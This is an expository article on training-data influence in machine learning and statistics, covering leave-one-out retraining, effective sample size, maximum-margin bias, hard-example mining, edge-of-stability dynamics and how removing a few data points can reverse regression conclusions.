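# When Model Training Depends on a Few Influential Examples

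## What it means for a few examples to carry the result

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from data. Each item of data, such as a labelled photograph or a stretch of text, is a training example. A loss function measures how far the model's output for an example is from the correct one. Training runs in many short rounds. In each round, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes, the system makes predictions for a batch of examples and computes a loss for each. It then finds the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, a step called an update.

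With parameters θ, examples z₁ to zₙ and a loss ℓ, the quantity that training lowers is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each update is a sum with one term per example. Every example has the same weight in the average, 1/n, but the gradients can differ greatly in size, and they can cancel or reinforce one another.

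Language models go through at least two such stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of online text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the loss on a passage as −Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens), which is large wherever the model gave the true next token a low probability. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller collection, often questions paired with good answers. It uses the same loss, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025).

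The influence of an example is how the trained model's behavior would differ if the example had been absent or had counted for more. In leave-one-out retraining, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) call the conceptual gold standard in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, one deletes the example, trains again and compares the two models. This takes a lot of computation even at small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to test the removal of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024 text sequences, because it repeated the full run and each of the 50 deletions with 50 random seeds. Repetition is useful because even models trained on identical data differ depending on their random starting point and the order of the examples. In a small regression network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the predicted and actual effects of single deletions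 showed almost no correlation until the researchers averaged over many runs.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an example's influence depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the data and the way the model is retrained. Even in a classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly, ranking the training images by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight.

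### Share, sufficiency and dependence

"A few examples carry the result" can mean several things. Let B(D) be the behaviour of a model trained on dataset D, such as its test accuracy, and let S be a small subset of D.

- Share is the fraction of some total that S holds. The total may be weight, gradient or influence.
- Sufficiency means that B(S) is about equal to B(D): training on S alone gives about the same result as training on everything.
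- Dependence means that B(D without S) is far from B(D): taking S out of the full data changes the result substantially.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes a similar distinction for the features of a single input, where one set of pixels may be sufficient for a prediction and another set necessary for it. A set of training examples can just as easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

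Suppose a dataset consists of one example copied a thousand times. The average loss over all the copies equals the loss on any one of them, so training on a single copy for the same number of updates gives the same model. Deleting up to 999 copies therefore doesn't change the model. Each copy is sufficient to produce it despite having only a thousandth of the weight in the average loss, but no particular copy is necessary.

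*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples, and the learner incurs a fixed penalty for each group with no example in training. With ten groups of 100, training on one example from each group does as well as training on all 1,000. Every example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, but removing a whole group adds that group's full penalty.

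Near-copies in a real language model show the same effect, though less cleanly. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 questions with five versions of each answer, differing by a single token. Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, against 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Each near-duplicate made less difference, yet the models learned the duplicated answers better. Given only the question, they reproduced those answers with a text-overlap score of 0.363, against 0.070 for unique ones.

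So adding up the individual effects of a group's members doesn't reliably measure the group's importance. For the thousand identical copies, the effects of deleting each one sum to zero, but deleting all of them removes everything the model could learn. When adding data, the sum can instead overstate the group's importance. Heo and colleagues note that two near-duplicates may each look valuable on their own, though adding both does about as much as adding one.

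The opposite case is a rare fact. Suppose 20 sentences in a corpus of a billion give the founding date of a small museum. They hold a fifty-millionth of the nominal weight, and training on them alone would not produce a usable language model. But if nothing else in the corpus points to the date, a model's ability to state it depends entirely on those 20 sentences. The example uses 20 because one mention would probably be too few. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that models trained on natural text rarely learned facts that occurred eight times or fewer, and that recall rose between about 10 and 100 occurrences.

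The same experiments show that rare facts have little effect on the overall loss. They compare pre-training in a four-bit number format with pre-training at higher precision, which retains rare facts better. On synthetic data, the two models' losses differ by 0.32 when every fact counts equally. The difference shrinks to 0.04 when each fact is weighted by how often it occurs, because half of the relevant tokens belong to facts that occur 256 times and that both models have learned.

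An image classifier's success on a test image can depend on a single training example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared models that had a given training image with models that lacked it. They looked for memorized training images whose presence raised the chance of classifying some test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found at least one for 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, and exactly one for 1,298 of these. Training on 70% of the data probably makes single images look somewhat more necessary than they are in full training, since some similar images are missing too. Even so, they found no such training image for the other 97% of the test set.

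Dependence is harder to identify for knowledge in language models, because sentences that don't state a fact can still be evidence for it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without chosen kinds of sentence. When they removed the sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern, accuracy on that pattern fell to chance or below for three of the four patterns in their larger runs. This is clear dependence, though on a whole class of sentences rather than a few examples. For facts, they removed every sentence that mentioned both items the fact connects, such as a country and its capital, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points in one corpus and 3.2 in the other.

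That small drop is the net result of many losses and gains. In the first corpus, the full model had learned about 113 of 601 testable facts, judging by its accuracy. The filtered model lost 52 of those, close to half, but got some facts right that the full model had missed. Each condition had one training run, so some of the losses and gains may be due to chance. The filtered model most likely retained the other facts by inferring them from related text or guessing well. *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly reports that removing the documents relevant to a fact does not always prevent a model from learning it, and that adding such documents does not guarantee that it will.

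A test of whether a result depends on particular examples needs to control for the amount of data removed. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) does this in experiments that gave an English model further training on Persian text. Deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject lowered one measure of recall to 24.4%, about the same as the English model's 24.1%. Deleting a similar amount of other text left accuracy almost unchanged. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) argues that showing an example contributed to a behaviour also requires the behaviour to change when the example is removed. It is not enough for the example's gradient to point in the same direction as the behaviour.

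### The effective number of examples

Share has a convenient summary, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for samples whose members count unequally. For weights w₁ to wₙ, the effective number of examples is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This measure equals n when all n examples have equal weight, as *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) notes in applying it to weighted samples. It equals k when k examples share all the weight equally.

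In a set of 1,000 examples, one might hold half the total weight while the other 999 split the rest evenly. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the numerator is 1. The heavy example contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the denominator. Each of the others contributes (0.5/999)², and all 999 together add about 0.00025. The effective number is 1/0.25025, or about 4.

An effective number of four means that an average with these weights is about as noisy as a plain average of four independent examples. It doesn't pick out four particular examples. If one example holds a share s of the total weight, the effective number cannot exceed 1/s², however large the dataset. In a dataset of a million examples, a single example with a tenth of the weight keeps the effective number below 100.

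*MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for molecular simulations, considers m points with a large weight and many points with weight 1. If the heavy points dominate the total weight, the effective number of points is roughly m. For example, if ten examples each weigh 10,000 times as much as each of the other 990, the effective number is about 10.2.

Weights in training can also be negative, as when an update pushes a model away from an answer. The formula can then give nonsensical results, such as an effective number of one third for weights of 1, 1 and −1. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) avoids this by using absolute values, which gives 3 in this example.

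The effective number reflects only each example's share, not whether the result depends on that example. The thousand identical copies have an effective number of 1,000, although one copy would be enough. The corpus with the museum's founding date has an effective number of a billion if every sentence counts equally, but the model still needs 20 particular sentences to learn the date.

A small fraction of the data can have a large share of the influence without any single example being dominant, because a small fraction of a pre-training corpus can still be a great many documents. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports estimates for language models of up to 52 billion parameters in which a small fraction of the training data made up most of the influence on a typical response, but each sequence had far too little influence to account for a sentence.

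### Neighbouring ideas, and where concentration arises

Concentration differs from overfitting, which is a gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Overfitting can occur even when every example contributes equally. Concentration also differs from memorization, which *SoK* (2023) defines as an example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example. Memorization can be widespread. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points.

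The loss function can concentrate training on a few examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the usual loss for language models, a token the model already predicts with confidence produces almost no gradient. Most of an update therefore comes from the tokens the model still predicts poorly. People also concentrate training when they choose the data, by discarding some examples and repeating others. In reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and a reward scores them, the reward determines which answers affect training, and researchers have even trained on a single problem.

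The practical consequences depend on whether the few examples are necessary for the result or only sufficient. If they are necessary, an error in them or their accidental omission can undo the result. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to change a model, exploits the same dependence by adding a small set that the changed behavior depends on. There is no such risk when the examples are only sufficient, since losing one of a thousand interchangeable copies is harmless.

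Dependence on a few examples is partly helpful to people who inspect training data, because they can read those examples. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for the smallest set of training points whose removal would flip a given prediction. A small set is a reason to trust the prediction less, but it also gives anyone contesting the prediction specific points to check, which may have wrong labels or no bearing on the case. When the evidence is spread over many near-copies, deleting one of them probably won't change the behaviour.

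## Why minimizing a loss shifts weight to a few examples

How much an example contributes to an update depends on how wrong the model still is about it. For the loss that most classifiers and language models use, the relation is exact. The model gives each possible answer k a score sₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct answer. Its slope with respect to each score is

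pₖ − 1 for the correct answer, and pₖ for every other answer.

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's score is −0.5. At a probability of 0.99, it is −0.01. If the scores are about equally sensitive to the parameters, an example at 0.5 contributes about fifty times as much to the update as one at 0.99. An example that the model has fitted well therefore contributes little to the update, even though it still counts in the average loss.

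Nobody has to intend this. Each update reduces the error on some examples, which reduces their part in the next update, so the share of the examples that the model still gets wrong goes up. (GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other, loses its signal in a similar way once all the answers score alike.)

### The maximum-margin result

The effect is easiest to follow in logistic regression, where the score w·x is a sum of the features of an input x, weighted by a parameter vector w. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. The margin of an example is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The example's gradient weight is the size of the loss's slope with respect to m, 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

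Data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. In that case, no finite w minimizes the loss, because doubling a w that separates the data doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent therefore keeps making w longer, although only its direction affects the predicted labels.

Suppose w has stopped changing direction, and two examples have margins of 1 and 2 when w has length 1. At length r the margins are r and 2r, so both examples are classified correctly at every length. At length 1 their gradient weights are 0.269 and 0.119, and the example nearer the decision boundary has 69% of the total. At length 5 the weights are 0.0067 and 0.000045, and the nearer example has 99.3%. Increasing the length of w from 1 to 5 therefore reduces the effective number of examples from 1.74 to 1.01.

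Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this leads. For large margins, the gradient weight is close to e⁻ᵐ. If w has length g and a nearly constant direction, an example whose margin at length 1 exceeds the smallest one by d has a weight of about e^(−gd) relative to the nearest example. That goes to zero as g grows, for any fixed gap d. Late updates therefore consist almost entirely of the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors. Since w is the sum of its updates, and the early ones become negligible beside its growing length, its direction ends up as a combination of the support vectors alone, with no negative coefficients. This is the condition that identifies the solution ŵ of another problem:

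minimize ‖w‖² subject to yₙ(w·xₙ) ≥ 1 for every example n.

Its solution is the maximum-margin classifier, the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, compute it directly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction, even though the loss has no margin term. After t steps, w(t) = ŵ log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets.

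The direction converges very slowly because its error falls only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Long before then, the training loss is tiny and every training example is correctly classified.

In the limit, training on the support vectors alone leads to the same direction as training on all the examples, so deleting any other example doesn't change the result. Removing a support vector usually does change it, because the boundary can then turn, unless a copy or an equally well-placed example remains. With d features there are usually at most d support vectors, so 10,000 separable examples with 20 features typically have 20 or fewer. But if every input is perpendicular to all the others, which requires at least as many features as examples, then every example is a support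 vector.

Giving an example extra weight has little effect in this limit. Multiplying its loss by c turns e⁻ᵐ into e^(−(m − log c)), the same as reducing its margin by log c. A hundredfold weight therefore reduces the margin by 4.6, which matters when margins are around 1 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in deep networks, where example weights mattered early in training but their effect faded over successive passes as long as the network could separate the training data. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that a loss with a slower, polynomial tail preserves the dependence on example weights. Under the logistic loss, then, removing a support vector can change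 the model a great deal even when giving it extra weight changes almost nothing.

### Methods that add to the effect

Some training methods deliberately give more weight to difficult examples. This is a problem when an example is mislabelled, because it is permanently difficult. For instance, 99 of 100 examples might have correct labels and a margin of 2, while the other has a wrong label and a margin of −5. Under the ordinary logistic loss, each correctly labelled example has a gradient weight of 0.119, while the mislabelled one has a weight of 0.993, or 7.8% of the total.

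Boosting combines many simple classifiers, adding them one at a time and giving more weight to the examples that the current combination gets wrong. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, an example with margin m has weight e⁻ᵐ, which has no upper limit. The mislabelled example then has a weight of 148, or 92% of the total, while each of the others has a weight of 0.135. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this unlimited weight as the reason that LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, tolerates wrong labels much better than AdaBoost.

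*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) cites a theorem by Long and Servedio that random label noise can mislead any boosting method with a convex loss, including LogitBoost. The theorem concerns specially constructed cases. According to a later paper's summary, quoted in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), there are separable datasets on which any nonzero rate of flipped labels reduces such a method, with a linear classifier, to random guessing. The 2014 paper tests a remedy called BrownBoost, whose loss flattens out for badly misclassified examples, so their weight falls again and the method in effect stops fitting them.

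Hard-example mining drops the easy examples. It has a long history in object detection, where most regions of an image are plain background that the detector soon learns to classify correctly. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) brought it to deep detectors and reported better accuracy. Training on only the ten highest-loss examples of the 100 above always includes the mislabelled one, and raises its share of the gradient weight from 7.8% to 48%.

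How much harm this does depends on how clean the labels are. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on the tenth of each large batch that had the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for random selection. When they gave 10% of the examples random labels, random selection still reached 85%, but high-loss selection ended at 28%. An earlier workshop version (2021) reports that the high-loss examples were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that methods of this kind degrade on noisy and corrupted data. Some scores for pruning datasets overrate noisy examples for the same reason.

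Mindermann and colleagues' own method takes the main model's loss on each example and subtracts the loss of a small model trained on separate data. A wrong label has a high loss under both models, so the difference is small and the method tends to skip it. The method reached 91% with and without the added noise. It also concentrated on a tenth of each batch and still worked well, so the damage comes from using loss alone to choose examples.

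Worst-group reweighting is meant to stop a model from doing well on average while doing badly on a minority. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, divides the data into known groups and minimizes the highest group loss, which *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (2023) writes as max over g of L(D_g, θ). If the 100 examples form five groups of 20, the mislabelled example raises its group's average loss from 0.13 to 0.37. That group then gets all the weight, and the mislabelled example holds 30% of the gradient weight within it. When the groups are unknown, a related method minimizes the average loss over a chosen fraction of examples, those with the highest loss. If that fraction is a tenth, the mislabelled example holds 48% of the gradient weight, the same as with mining.

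Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested this second method on three datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair in face photographs, it raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Average accuracy also became unstable, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points across passes through the data, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. When the researchers then ignored the small fraction of examples with the highest losses in each batch, worst-group accuracy rose to 72.2%. On a dataset of online comments, the method did no better than ordinary training (63.9% against 64.6%) until they made the same change, which brought it to 68.0%. The figures for all the methods are favourable because the researchers used group labels to choose the best model from each run.

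A third experiment tests the explanation more directly. Worst-case training did worse than ordinary training at predicting reoffending from 5,049 criminal-justice records. After Zhai and colleagues removed 1,000 high-loss records, worst-case training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, it deteriorated again, while ordinary training hardly changed. Group DRO is still widely used, for instance to set the mixture of sources for pre-training language models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists sensitivity to outliers as its known weakness.

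### Why some rare examples are worth fitting

Discarding every high-loss example would avoid the problem of wrong labels, but it could also remove the only examples of rare cases. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why the most accurate networks fit even outliers and apparent mistakes. His model treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The learner can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example from it.

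Some subpopulations will then appear in the training data exactly once. If such an example comes from a group that makes up about 1/n of the population, where n is the size of the training set, similar cases will probably appear at test time, so fitting it is useful. If it comes from a far rarer group, fitting it is almost useless. A learner can't distinguish these two kinds of example when it has only one from each group, so it has to fit both to benefit from the useful ones.

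Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on the error that results from not fitting examples seen only once. In its simplest form, with correct labels, expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong. τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. For n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i), τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples appear once, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

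The same argument applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one from its subpopulation, the learner has nothing to check the label against, so trusting it is the best policy as long as labels are usually right. In a common subpopulation, however, the learner can detect a wrong label by comparing it with the other examples, and fitting it can do harm.

Feldman and Zhang's experiments, which also produced the ImageNet figures on single influential images, tested this account. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. They deleted all the training images in those pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of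 the overall drop in accuracy. Feldman and Zhang note that the pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, an artifact of how the dataset was collected. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and in most of these the two images looked alike but did not come from the same series.

This dependence is scattered, since each rare image matters to one or two test cases and the overall accuracy depends on hundreds of rare images together. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the test to language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare cases also helps a model handle new combinations of them. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results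 apply to more typical datasets.

### Learning at the edge of stability

The step size also affects which examples a network learns. Along any direction in parameter space, the loss has a curvature λ, which measures how fast the slope changes. With step size η, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from the bottom of a valley by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. During training, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stay near that value, a regime called the edge of stability, while the loss continues to fall, though unevenly.

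*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) traced the unevenness to small groups of unusual examples. In CIFAR-10, images with a bright blue background usually show a plane, but not always. A training step that strengthens the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on planes and raises it on other images with sky in the background, and the next step does the reverse. The losses of the two groups swing in opposite directions by growing amounts until the overall loss spikes. Rosenfeld and Risteski picked out such groups partly by eye, and they conjecture that the groups cause the edge of stability.

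A study from June 2026 adds an intervention. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images in every step. They tracked 200 of them, in four groups of 50:

- typical images with correct labels
- images near the boundary between the classes
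- typical images with flipped labels
- artificial outliers, made by pushing typical images far away from the opposite class

Each run was split into two branches when the curvature first reached 2/η, where η is the step size. One branch continued unchanged, at the edge. The other continued with half the step size, which doubled the threshold and kept that branch away from the edge for a time. The branches had identical histories up to the split and were compared at equal values of step size times number of steps.

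With squared error as the loss, staying at the edge sped up learning on the outliers and mislabelled images and slowed it on the typical and boundary images. The outliers' advantage largely disappeared when the researchers pushed each one equally far but in its own random direction. For a group to benefit, its gradient has to line up with the direction of greatest curvature and stay large. Under cross-entropy, the network soon fitted the correctly labelled outliers, which shrank their error weights and therefore their gradient, so only the mislabelled images gained from the edge.

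Among the natural images, the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its gradient's alignment with that direction rose from −0.11 before the edge to 0.39 at the edge. This moderate correlation reversed later in training. The trade-off also weakened as the number of classes grew. On small ImageNet images, it held with two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group learned faster away from the edge. The study removed no examples, so it didn't measure dependence, but the results show that an ordinary setting such as the step size changes how learning is divided among examples.

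### Where the theory stops

The maximum-margin theorem applies to a linear classifier on fixed features, but a deep network also learns its features. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network, using features learned from all the data. Then 38 images passed their threshold for memorization, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The network had fit rare cases mostly through the features it learned, and the theorem does not cover feature learning.

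Language models also violate the assumption that the loss can approach zero. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, points out that the same context recurs in a corpus with different continuations, so the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Suppose a context occurs 100 times, followed 60 times by one word and 40 times by another. A model that predicts exactly 60% and 40% has the lowest possible loss. Each occurrence still produces a gradient, whereas fitted examples in logistic regression drop out one by one. The gradients cancel because, for the first word's score, the 60 occurrences contribute 60 × (−0.4) and the other 40 contribute 40 × 0.6. Thrampoulidis proves that, for a linear model under suitable conditions, a margin still governs part of the solution. This margin is the separation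 between words that follow a context and words that never do.

Mindermann and colleagues note that training on web-scale data also often takes a single pass or less. Each example used then contributes to only one update, weighted by the model's error on it at that moment, so its share of the gradient can't grow over repeated passes. The error weighting still determines which tokens dominate each batch, but the model doesn't train for long on data it has already fitted, as the limit theorem requires.

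The optimizer can also affect which examples determine the boundary. Language-model training normally uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each parameter by the recent size of its gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that full-batch Adam also maximizes a margin, but measures it relative to the largest single parameter instead of the length of w, so different examples may be nearest the boundary. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one example per step, it recovers the ordinary maximum-margin classifier on some datasets. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that a tiny constant in Adam's formula, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, makes full-batch training approach one of these two solutions first and the other only much later. Which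 few examples determine the boundary can therefore depend on when training stops.

Gradient clipping, another standard part of language-model training, shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. It usually acts on the gradient of the whole batch, so a batch with one extreme example moves the model less, but that example's share of the batch gradient stays the same.

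## How removing a few data points can reverse a conclusion

Linear regression predicts an outcome y from one or more features x, each multiplied by a coefficient. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. The same data always give the same fit, and a formula gives the fit that would remain after deleting any set of examples, so one can calculate exactly how much the fit depends on them. The conclusions of many studies in economics and medicine depend on the sign of a single coefficient, such as the effect of a treatment. If removing a few data points changes that sign, it reverses the study's conclusion.

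### Leverage and the removal formulas

A least-squares line through the origin has one coefficient, the slope θ = Σxy / Σx². Suppose nine points lie at (1, 0) and one lies at (10, 10). The slope is 100/109, or about 0.917. Without the last point, every y is 0, so the slope is 0.

A point's residual and leverage determine how far its removal moves the line. The residual r is the outcome minus the fitted value. The leverage h measures how strongly the point's position lets it pull the line towards itself. For a line through the origin, h = x² / Σx². The far point has a leverage of 100/109, or 0.917, and a residual of only 0.826. Each of the other points has a leverage of 0.009.

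The slope of this line is an average of the points' individual slopes, y/x, weighted by their leverages. The leverages add up to 1, so each one is that point's share of the total weight. The effective number of examples is 1.19. The far point alone gives a slope of 1, so it is nearly enough to produce the result, and the result also depends on it.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, start from the standard formula for removing a single point i:

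θ − θ₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Here X is the table of features, with one row per example. For a line through the origin, XᵀX is Σx². For the far point, the numerator is 10 × 0.826 / 109 = 0.0758 and the denominator is 0.0826. Dividing them gives 0.917, which is the whole slope.

They also derive a formula for removing a set S:

θ − θ₋ₛ = (X₋ₛᵀ X₋ₛ)⁻¹ Xₛᵀ rₛ

The subscript s marks the removed rows, and −s marks the rows that remain. For a line through the origin, the change in slope is the sum of x·r over the removed points, divided by the sum of x² over the remaining points. Each removal adds a term to the numerator but also shrinks the denominator, so the effects of removing each point alone generally don't add up to the effect of removing them all together.

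### Why first-order estimates fall short

The numerator of the single-point formula, 0.076 for the far point, is the first-order estimate of the change. It comes from the influence function, which measures how fast the result changes when the point's weight changes slightly. The estimate needs no refitting, which is why researchers use versions of it for neural networks. In this example, the estimate is too small by a factor of 12.

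The error comes from extrapolating a curve as if it were a straight line. If the far point has weight w and the others have weight 1, the slope is 100w / (9 + 100w). Reducing w from 1 to 0.5 lowers the slope only from 0.917 to 0.847, but the slope is 0.526 at w = 0.1 and 0.1 at w = 0.01. At full weight, the line passes close to the far point, so the residual is small and a slight change in weight barely moves the slope. As the weight falls, the residual grows and the slope becomes more sensitive to the weight.

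Moving the point from (10, 10) to (100, 100) makes the mismatch much worse. The exact effect of removing it rises to 0.999, while the first-order estimate falls to 0.0009.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that the first-order estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. Because leverage varies from point to point, ranking points by the estimate can put the wrong one first. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, give an extreme example with 1,000 points scattered around a line with slope −1 and one outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The fitted slope was almost 1 with the outlier and almost −1 without it. The first-order method removed an ordinary point instead of the outlier, so the slope stayed positive.

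Correcting each point's estimate for its leverage does not solve the problem for groups. Suppose the first example has two points at (10, 10) instead of one. The slope is 0.957. Removing either far point lowers it by 0.040 because the other keeps the slope high, an effect statisticians call masking. Removing both lowers the slope to 0. The exact individual effects add up to only 0.079, less than a tenth of the joint effect.

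Hu and colleagues prove that removing c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.478 each, removing both has 24 times the effect. They also describe cancellation, in which removing either of two points has a large effect but removing both has a smaller one. Sums of first-order estimates can also be unreliable in small neural networks, where Heo and colleagues found that using them to choose training subsets did worse than choosing at random.

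### The Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation

The most influential set of size k is the set of k points whose removal changes a chosen result the most. Finding it by trial is rarely possible. There are more than a billion ways to choose 4 points out of 400, so if each analysis took a second, testing them all would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a fast approximation, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). It works as follows:

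1. Choose the quantity that would have to change. For a change of sign this is the coefficient itself, and for a change in statistical significance it is one end of the confidence interval.
2. Give every data point a weight of 1 and run the analysis once.
3. Calculate how fast the quantity changes with each point's weight. Removing a point lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated effect of removal is minus this rate.
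4. Sort the points by estimated effect. Take those that would move the quantity furthest in the chosen direction, up to a limit such as 1% of the data, and add up their effects.
5. Remove those points and run the analysis again.

If the conclusion changes in the second run, this proves that removing a small set of data points can change it, however rough the approximation that found the set. The most influential set of that size would change the result at least as much. If the conclusion doesn't change, a more influential set may still exist. The method applies to most estimators that vary smoothly with the weights, including least squares.

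Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on household business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88, so the trial had found no significant effect. They used the method to estimate that removing one particular household would raise this figure by 4.95, and the actual estimate without that household was 0.4. Without 15 households, the estimate was 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain.

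The first-order estimate was accurate here because no household had high leverage. In a regression on a yes-or-no treatment, a household's leverage is one divided by the number of households in its group, so it is tiny in a trial this large. The influence came from large residuals. Removing the single household cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so its reported profit must have been extreme.

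The finding of "no significant effect" depends on those 15 households, but they are far from enough to produce it alone. Other results were much less fragile. Broderick and colleagues could reverse some findings of a study of Medicaid in Oregon by removing less than 1% of the data, while some results in the studies they examined held even when they removed 5% or even 10%.

### Why small standard errors are no protection

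According to Broderick and colleagues, whether removing a few data points can reverse a conclusion depends mainly on a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the change needed to reverse the conclusion, and the noise is the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of data points. This puts the noise on the scale of individual data points, so unlike the standard error, it does not shrink as N grows.

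Removing the highest 1% of N normally distributed values with standard deviation σ lowers their average by about 0.027σ, whatever N is. The standard error of the average is σ/√N, so the removal moves the average by 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 values and by 27 with a million. An effect can therefore be highly statistically significant and still depend on 1% of the data, even when the model is correct and there are no outliers.

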